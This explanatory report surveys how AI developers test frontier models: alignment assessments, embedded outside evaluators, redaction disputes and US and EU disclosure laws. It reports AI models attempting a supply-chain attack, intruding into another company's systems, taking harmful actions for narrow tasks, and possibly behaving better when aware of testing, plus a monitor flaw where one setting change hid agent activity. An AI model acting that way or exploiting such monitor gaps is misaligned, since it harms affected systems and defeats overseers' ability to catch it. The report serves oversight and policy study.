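Anthropic's release report for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 combines most of these methods. Mowshowitz's review goes through the report's alignment assessment part by part. Anthropic looked for reward hacking during training, gave the model impossible tasks, and examined its behaviour in pilot use. It also ran the automated audit and tested honesty, self-serving bias and attempts to escape from sealed environments. The assessment also covers testing by the UK AI Security Institute, inspection of the model's internals, and the model's ability to control what its written reasoning reveals. Anthropic also ran a "goal-guarding" evaluation to test whether the model would try to protect its existing goals from further training.

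Anthropic also tested whether the model would publish harmful material to public package registries, where programmers download shared code. The September report on Mythos 5.1 had no separate section on this. Planting bad code in a registry, where it can reach everyone who installs it, is one form of the supply-chain attack that Mythos 5 attempted in July. Adding such a test after an incident is sensible, but it also shows how much the choice of tests depends on what has already gone wrong.

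Anthropic concluded that the overall risk from misalignment remained low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed. Evaluation awareness rose to 43%, and this finding most affects how far readers can trust the rest. cheema credits Anthropic with measuring this awareness and acknowledging that it affects the company's confidence in the model's safety, but found the wording of the results confusing and the disclosure incomplete. It is therefore unclear how common awareness was. Without an estimate of how awareness affected the model's behaviour, readers can't tell how much to discount the audit scores.

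Anthropic bases its conclusion about risk on more than these tests. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four grounds for thinking that severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed: the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad conduct, and an examination of how Anthropic trained the models in question. The report makes separate claims about the models' ability to act covertly and the chance that monitoring would prevent harm. One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

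A developer can also find a fault in testing and underestimate its consequences. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the summer's cybersecurity incidents partly to its models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both tendencies in earlier system cards.

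## Tests by outside evaluators

Most of the evidence for a safety claim comes from the company that wants to release the model. An outside evaluator has less reason to hope for a good result and may use methods that the developer's staff haven't thought of.

Outside experts can review a developer's tests without running their own. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it retrained a copy to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. Few organisations outside the large AI companies could have repeated that work, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods over several weeks. OpenAI changed the retraining process in response to some of their suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting the others.

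Outside evaluators depend on the developer for nearly everything they see. The developer chooses which version of the model to give them, what to tell them about it and how long they have to test it. Even if they find no faults, there may be some in parts they couldn't access.

Even generous access can fall short if it covers only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three problems with such testing: it comes too late for internal deployment, the model may recognise that it is being tested, and many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for instance on whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs.

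### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. Each level sets how much access evaluators have to the model and how much information they get about it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What an evaluator can establish | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
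| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the outputs | Minimal, such as the model's standing instructions and a list of safeguards | That some dangerous abilities or jailbreaks exist | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also retrain the model on chosen data and see some internal values | Substantial, such as the developer's test methods and the filters' error rates | A more reliable upper limit on the model's abilities | A large jump in capability |
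| AL3 | White-box: see and change the model's internal activity | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and red-team transcripts | Hidden abilities or conduct, and whether the developer's own results hold up | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The developer can give black-box evaluators more access than an ordinary customer gets, such as a helpful-only model, earlier checkpoints or the model's unedited reasoning. This helps them tell whether the model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. But evaluators can try only a tiny share of all possible requests, so their results depend heavily on how good they are at elicitation.

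Grey-box access lets evaluators make some measurements with far fewer queries. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word and then picks one, but a black-box evaluator sees only the pick. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 tries, the rule of three implies that a black-box evaluator would have to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator with access to the probabilities could read the answer's probability after asking once. Retraining the model on chosen data can also bring out abilities that prompts alone did not, which matters most for a claim that the model is unable to do something.

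White-box access is most useful for testing claims about a model's behavior. Apollo Research raised the concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might partly reflect its awareness of being tested. An evaluator who can only send requests can do little to measure this effect, but one with white-box access could change the model's internal activity to try to suppress the awareness and see whether deception rises, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

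Information about the developer's own tests can matter as much as access to the model. In one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Even if accurate, that assurance doesn't let METR check how OpenAI got those results.

Charnock and colleagues based the access levels on published work and discussions with experts. They did not give several teams different access to the same model and compare what each found. Evaluators with AL3 access plausibly find more problems than those with AL1, and other research on attacks that use a model's internals supports this, but nobody can yet say how many more for a given model.

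### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded assessment gives outsiders employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. It is meant to show whether the company's monitoring works, which even full access to a model wouldn't reveal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first one, which METR carried out at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents.

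The METR employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. In one case, changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and no test of the model alone could have found it. But one person working for three weeks on part of a system can't show that the rest is sound, and Anthropic keeps changing the system.

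The idea spread quickly after that. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating its models' intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise.

Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access, which it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

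These terms are much better than the ones METR had just worked under. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have blocked their review entirely but did not, and it made no redactions.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors a month later. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms of those two organisations' agreements. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of all four.

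| Arrangement | Scope and access | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March (one person, three weeks) | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | Public report without some sensitive details |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October (about 2.5 full-time staff, 11 weeks) | Whether AI is speeding up research; internal data and interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had |
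| METR at Anthropic, announced in October (six people, ongoing) | Employee-like access | No veto; narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks from early December) | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; a handful of models | OpenAI may request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
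| METR at OpenAI (first of two planned assessments) | Misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Independent publication; OpenAI may redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal activity of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than "employee level" access, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but concluded that they don't meet the pledge.

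The most serious of these limits is the restriction on what Transluce can publish about internal-only models. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but if it finds that OpenAI's alignment tests fail on that model, the public won't learn of it from the report. The full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company will at least be able to read it.

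Much of what Apollo Research learns will come from conversations, but it can't publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is a sensible compromise because readers can then discount the related finding.

Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to assessment, because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems. This may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less evidence of their safety than an assessment would.

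### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic's claims about automated research are a good test of what embedded access can offer the public, because much of the evidence is secret. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse data.

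METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%.

The published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement about redactions. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

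METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of a general index of AI capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

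METR's overall judgement is hardly more precise than these estimates, since METR would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. The redactions therefore probably hide little that would help readers judge the size of the speed-up.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI progress from accelerating further over the coming year. This matters for the safety of future models. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so readers have to take the finding on trust.

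METR's factor of two includes speed-ups from every cause, whereas Anthropic's argument about its own threshold concerned only a doubling attributable to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it has raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1), or 1.8 times the old rate, just under a doubling. If the overall pace had tripled, the same share would mean AI had raised it to 2.6 times the old rate. Cotra, writing separately from METR's report, thought the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed.

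METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the main estimate as the judgement of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment. A second opinion would help most when data are ambiguous, but other researchers can't give one without seeing the data.

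### How much is METR's word worth?

Readers cannot see the evidence in the redacted parts, so they have to rely on METR's account of it. The value of that account depends on whether METR would have published the opposite conclusion if the data had supported it.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report on automated research and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the company's use of a staff survey because its small sample and framing made it poor evidence about the overall level of risk.

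METR's access also let it compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In August, the public version stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

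Nobody with only the public version could have discovered this. The discovery is the clearest benefit of METR's access, and it didn't require publishing the confidential data. The two versions don't contradict each other, but someone who read only the public one would have been too confident that Anthropic was below the threshold.

In a letter of 4 December to a British parliamentary committee, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. This gives the conclusions some further support, though less than if they were plainly against the company's interests. Amodei has been calling for the industry to slow down, and White's letter cites the speed of progress as the reason, so the findings also support the company's public position.

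White refused to give the committee the unredacted report, but acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity justifies withholding the material from the public, but not from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December. Confidential review would still help, especially by someone with the technical skill to redo METR's analysis, because the public would no longer depend on one organisation's reading of the data.

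### Why developers limit access

White justified the redactions by saying that the information could help other AI developers move faster. This concern is partly commercial, but it is also about safety, since publishing a faster way to train models could speed up the whole industry. Outsiders cannot judge whether the information is that useful without seeing it.

Giving outsiders access to a model carries risks. The probabilities that help a grey-box evaluator can also reveal the model's size and structure. An evaluator who retrains the model or studies its filters learns how to defeat them, and a leak of that work would help attackers. People who assess several companies may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. METR, for example, now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

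Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site reduces some security risks of outside testing. Remote testing may require the developer to send login details over the internet, whereas visiting evaluators can use company computers in a secure room. But visitors also overhear conversations and see things unrelated to their work. Developers can restrict visitors to the systems they need, log what they do, check material before it leaves and bar them from joining a competitor for a time afterwards. Some senior US bank examiners face a one-year ban on working for a bank they have supervised. With strong enough rules, an on-site evaluator might be less likely than an ordinary employee to take secrets to a rival.

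Assessments also take staff time, for vetting visitors, preparing data and answering questions. Standard contracts and a single coordinator for the visit would reduce this work. The shortage of qualified evaluators is harder to fix. An organisation that sends six people to one company for months has fewer people left to test new models before release, at least until it can hire more.

The remaining worry is that an assessment could embarrass the developer, or worse. An assessor might find that a monitoring system failed after the company had publicly praised it, and a court might demand the assessor's records, as one did with a consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. Charnock and colleagues answer that developers mostly have to accept this risk, because an assessment that could never find anything embarrassing would not reassure anyone. They also mention that a contract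 could let the developer withdraw before publication, but that would in effect restore the veto and undo much of what the October terms achieved.

### Independence

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR cannot restrain Anthropic. Gyges points out that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR itself says that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

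METR's record of public criticism is fair evidence against the charge that it is too friendly to find fault, but METR lacks a bank examiner's authority. Bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank can't dismiss them because it dislikes their findings. METR is at Anthropic at the company's invitation. An evaluator in that position may soften its criticism, or choose less awkward questions, without anybody asking it to. No outsider could detect this from the published reports.

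Developers can also refuse outside testing. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute. If companies prefer evaluators they find easier to work with, evaluators have an incentive to accommodate them.

Money creates a weaker version of the same pressure. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment or free use of its models, and says that no payment depends on the result. Some assessors decline the offer. Declining reduces the pressure, but an evaluator that needs a company's models to do its work still depends on that company.

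If developers can block the publication of outside reviews, the published record can mislead readers even when every report in it is honest. Suppose 20 of 100 reviews find a serious fault, and developers block half of those 20. Readers would see 10 critical reviews out of 90, or 11%, and could not tell that the true share was 20%. There is no evidence that Anthropic used its veto in this way. If evaluators had the right to disclose that a review took place, even when its publication was blocked, readers could count the missing reviews.

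Ordinary testing agreements can restrict what outside evaluators publish. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 required testers to get written approval before publishing their work and treated the output of unreleased models as confidential. One excerpt allowed researchers to publish results from a model's public version without approval. A tester who found a serious problem before release might therefore have been unable to warn the public without approval until the model was already in use.

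The AI Evaluator Forum has proposed a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for outside testing, including enough technical access for evaluators to assess the characteristics they are examining. Charnock and colleagues note that the standard doesn't specify which kind of access each evaluation needs, and their three levels of access are meant to help determine this. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. It will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers can tell whether Transluce found no problem or couldn't test for one.

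Charnock and colleagues recommend stronger terms for embedded assessments. Evaluators should work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every three months and receive whatever they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse. Developers should be able to redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and evaluators should disclose whether a redaction affects their conclusions. Serious concerns should go to the board or a similar body, and the developer should publish its response.

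Better terms won't help much if there is no definite claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that people are discussing how to verify and audit safety before companies have made any structured claims to verify. The science of measuring whether a model might escape human control is young and has no settled methods.

Apollo Research's work at OpenAI starts from four claims that evidence could contradict: training did not reward models for undermining their developers' control, strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, it has not happened in internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A single well-documented attempt during internal use would disprove the third claim. The first is much harder to settle, because evaluators must judge what a model could have learned from a very large amount of training.

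## What reporting standards, laws and pledges require

A developer can run a careful biology test but publish too little about it for outsiders to judge the result. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard with 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They based the criteria on faults they had noticed in published release reports, then revised them after comments from 23 experts, some at AI companies. STREAM is voluntary. The EU and California impose legal duties, but their rules are much less detailed about how a developer must describe a test.

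### The STREAM criteria

A report that meets the minimum for a criterion earns half a point, and one that gives more detail earns a full point. The criteria fall into six groups, which roughly follow the stages of a test, from its design to the decision it informs.

Three criteria connect the test to a threat. The developer must name the ability it is measuring and explain who might misuse it and how. It must state which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability, and say whether it chose those scores before running the test. It must also include a sample question and answer, with dangerous details redacted if necessary, and say whether the sample is typical.

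In one of STREAM's invented examples, a developer records in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems. The questions are multiple choice and undergraduates score 60%, so a model that scores lower is probably not an expert. A score above 60% would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work. Without this explanation, a reader might treat scores of 59% and 61% as equally strong evidence.

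Nine criteria cover the questions and the marking. The report must give the number of questions and, if the developer used only part of a longer test, how it chose them. It must describe the form of the answers and the scoring, including any departure from the test maker's recommended method, and explain who wrote the answer key and who checked it. Three of the nine apply only when people mark written answers, and cover the markers' qualifications, their instructions and how often they agreed. Another three apply when a language model does the marking, and require the developer to identify that model, describe how it marked and report whether anyone compared its marks with a person's. These details matter partly because models have given higher marks to answers from their own model family.

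Under the three criteria for elicitation, the developer should report which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were on, and which prompts, tools, repeated attempts and limits on time or text it used. If the tested version differs from the released one, full credit requires an estimate of the difference in ability. McCaslin and colleagues also favour testing with and without safeguards, as Bowen and colleagues do.

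The three criteria on the model's performance require suitable summary figures, a measure of uncertainty with the number of runs, and results under other test conditions. Another invented example shows why one figure is not enough. A model averages 47.3% in its standard runs, but its best run scores 68.8%. With better supporting software, more time and the best of five answers, its average rises to 63.7%. A developer with a danger line at 60% could report the model as below or above that line, depending on which figure it published.

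Five criteria cover what a model's score is compared with. A developer that compares the model with people must describe who they were, how they scored, and how much time, help and motivation they had. Experts who don't try hard produce a low baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer with no human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison. Comparing with older models is convenient but risky, because a series of small improvements can hide that the latest model has become dangerous.

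The last five criteria cover the conclusion. The report must:

- state what the developer concluded about the risk, and which evidence it relied on
- state what results would have changed that conclusion, and whether the developer registered them beforehand
- predict how much better the model might do within three to six months, or one to two years if anyone can download the weights
- state how long the safety staff had to consider the results before release
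- describe any important uncertainty or disagreement about what the results meant

The criterion on time requires developers to disclose how much time staff had to consider the results, but sets no minimum. A developer that reports two days earns the same credit as one that reports two weeks.

Some of these details could help an attacker or a competitor. A developer can omit them without losing credit if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that body's statement about them in the release report. Readers then have to trust that body, but they no longer depend entirely on the developer.

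STREAM measures only how well a developer describes its tests, so a badly designed test can get a full score if the description is complete. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. STREAM also covers only benchmarks, and its first version does not list the further details needed to report uplift trials and red-teaming.

### Three release reports compared with STREAM

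*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the standard to three release reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Two of the three researchers usually scored each benchmark independently, then all three resolved disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment.

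Twenty-three criteria applied, counting alternatives as one. A developer that combined the best practices of all three companies would have met 16 of them at least partly, including eight fully. No company came close to this on any single benchmark. At best, OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. OpenAI was also inconsistent within its report, meeting only 8 of 22 criteria for a set of long questions about biological risk.

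Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of those comparisons is rough because the experts took a harder version of the test. Even so, a reader who saw only that the new model beat the old one would have missed how capable both had become.

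The o3 report shows how a test's format can hide progress. OpenAI used a version of SecureBio's virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. When SecureBio later tested the two models on its recommended version, which requires picking every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have followed this recommendation because SecureBio had not yet published it, but the report's readers had no way to know that scores on the easier format might have reached their ceiling.

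Anthropic reported results from a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but published none of them, so readers could not tell whether they tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. Publishing one redacted question would have helped, with little risk that later models would learn the test from it.

None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. The missing items included sample questions, full details of elicitation and a clear statement of what would have changed the company's conclusion. The last gap is the most serious, because a developer that never states what would count as a dangerous result can explain away almost any result. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not state how they would combine into a higher risk rating. Mowshowitz later made a similar complaint about Mythos 5.2.

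The comparison is small, and all three researchers helped write the standard they applied. They acknowledge that reasonable people could score some items differently. The reports they scored also came out before STREAM did. Reed and colleagues think reports have become more detailed over time, so those published in late 2026 may not be missing the same seven items.

### Evaluation Cards

A standard like STREAM requires someone to fill in a form or mark a report by hand. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a system that collects published results automatically and shows readers what is missing. At the time of writing, the system covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. It is separate from the similarly named EvalCards template of Dhar and colleagues.

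The system lets readers trace how a score was produced. If someone reports that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH", the card shows which collection the result came from, which version of the benchmark and which group of questions were used, and how the score was calculated. Readers need these details because two scores with the same label may measure different things.

Each card also has four signals that show whether a reader could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. There are no grades or pass marks. Researchers see the warnings as a list of missing settings, and policymakers can read the same warnings in plain language.

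Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answer. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. In 180 cases, both a developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model and benchmark. The outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

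Independent confirmation was rare too. 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks had results from only one party. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 groups of results, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the system uses the same cut-off for every test, even those with few questions. But the figure is a good reason not to rely on one company's score when it is close to a danger threshold.

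These numbers describe AI testing in general. Most of the results come from public leaderboards and shared databases, and the dangerous-capability tests behind a safety claim are often private. The system also can't count details that its sources didn't record. It adds scale to STREAM because it can track thousands of models as new results appear, whereas Reed and colleagues had to hold meetings to score three reports.

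### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The company that supplies such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

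The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is much more detailed. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

A company that signs the safety part of the Code must send a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. In the report, the company must justify its judgement that the risks are acceptable, with details of its safety margins, and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how it made its decision and include its evaluation results. A report with these contents is close to a safety case. By signing, the company also promises not to go ahead if it can't conclude that the risks are acceptable.

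The company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it can still reach a lenient conclusion. Unlike with an ordinary release report, a regulator receives the reasoning, normally without redactions, and can challenge it. The public may see only a summary.

The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, with two main exceptions. A company can skip this testing if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the full process, or if the company searched early and found no qualified evaluators. The second exception could be important because evaluators are in short supply.

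The Code requires that evaluation teams have enough time to design, run and analyse their tests, and gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods. That figure is guidance, so a company could argue that a particular test needed less time, but it would have to make that argument to a regulator.

If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full Model Report up to 15 business days after release, though it still has to send an interim report explaining why it went ahead with the release. The AI Office may therefore not receive most of the evidence until three weeks after the model is released.

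The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the first of three similar state laws, on 29 September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The full text is available in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

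It covers a narrower range of risks than most people associate with AI safety. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

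A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information is enough.

The law does not require any particular test or any level of safety. A developer could comply with the rule on outside evaluators by reporting that it had used none. It could also publish a summary far too short to satisfy STREAM, with no sample questions, elicitation details or confidence intervals.

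SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, and this rule has more force. Suppose one company promises three weeks of outside biology testing before each release, another promises "appropriate" testing, and both test for two days. The first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, so the law gives companies a reason to promise less. The first company could also weaken its promise, and if the change is material, it has 30 days afterward to publish the new framework and a justification.

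Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company might break this rule if it reported a low score on a test of weapons knowledge as proof that its model lacked dangerous knowledge, without mentioning that the model had refused most of the questions. It would have a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

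The developer may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted original for five years.

Internal deployment gets less public scrutiny. The law's definition of "deploy" covers only giving a model to outsiders, so a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report when its own staff start using one. A large developer instead sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

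Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is hurt, or if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot in September injured nobody, so on the published facts it is doubtful that the law would have required a report.

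The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. This maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group and negligible for the largest. Bad publicity from a lawsuit may worry a company more than the penalty.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this light approach. It argues that AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule could soon be out of date, but that waiting for certainty could expose people to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies choose their own methods and disclose the evidence, which governments can check and use to write better laws later. The report accepts that California still needs more capacity for evaluation.

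The state can verify a summary only if somebody has the skill and access to test the evidence behind it. For now, much depends on employees reporting problems. The law protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation or a serious danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which became law the following March, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The changes brought the act close to California's law. Its statement of purpose, in the amended text from the New York State Senate, repeats a sentence from the California law about developers "taking due care".

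The bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version dropped the ban and relies on disclosure instead. A company can more easily tell whether it has published a report than whether a risk is unreasonable, but disclosure protects people only indirectly.

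Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026) explains. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, they must also publish a transparency report no later than the model's release, with summaries of risk assessments and of the part outsiders played. California has the same requirements at release. For violations in New York, Hochul's office announced maximum penalties of $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones.

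New York also gives its Department of Financial Services power to write further rules. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office there, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Without a current statement, it cannot develop or run a frontier model in the state. The statement covers matters such as the company's names, addresses and owners, and the developer does not have to prove that any model is safe. The fine for failing to file or correct a statement is $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

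In July 2026, Illinois enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315), which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that neither California nor New York has such a requirement.

According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law also requires large developers to publish and update a framework, and to release a transparency report with summaries of their risk assessments before they deploy a new model. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

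The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but audits don't start until a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the Attorney General can enforce the penalties.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from documenting a company's procedures to demonstrating that they work. This could fill a gap, since the first embedded assessment at Anthropic found weaknesses in the company's monitoring that no public document had revealed. How much auditors find will depend on their access and technical skill.

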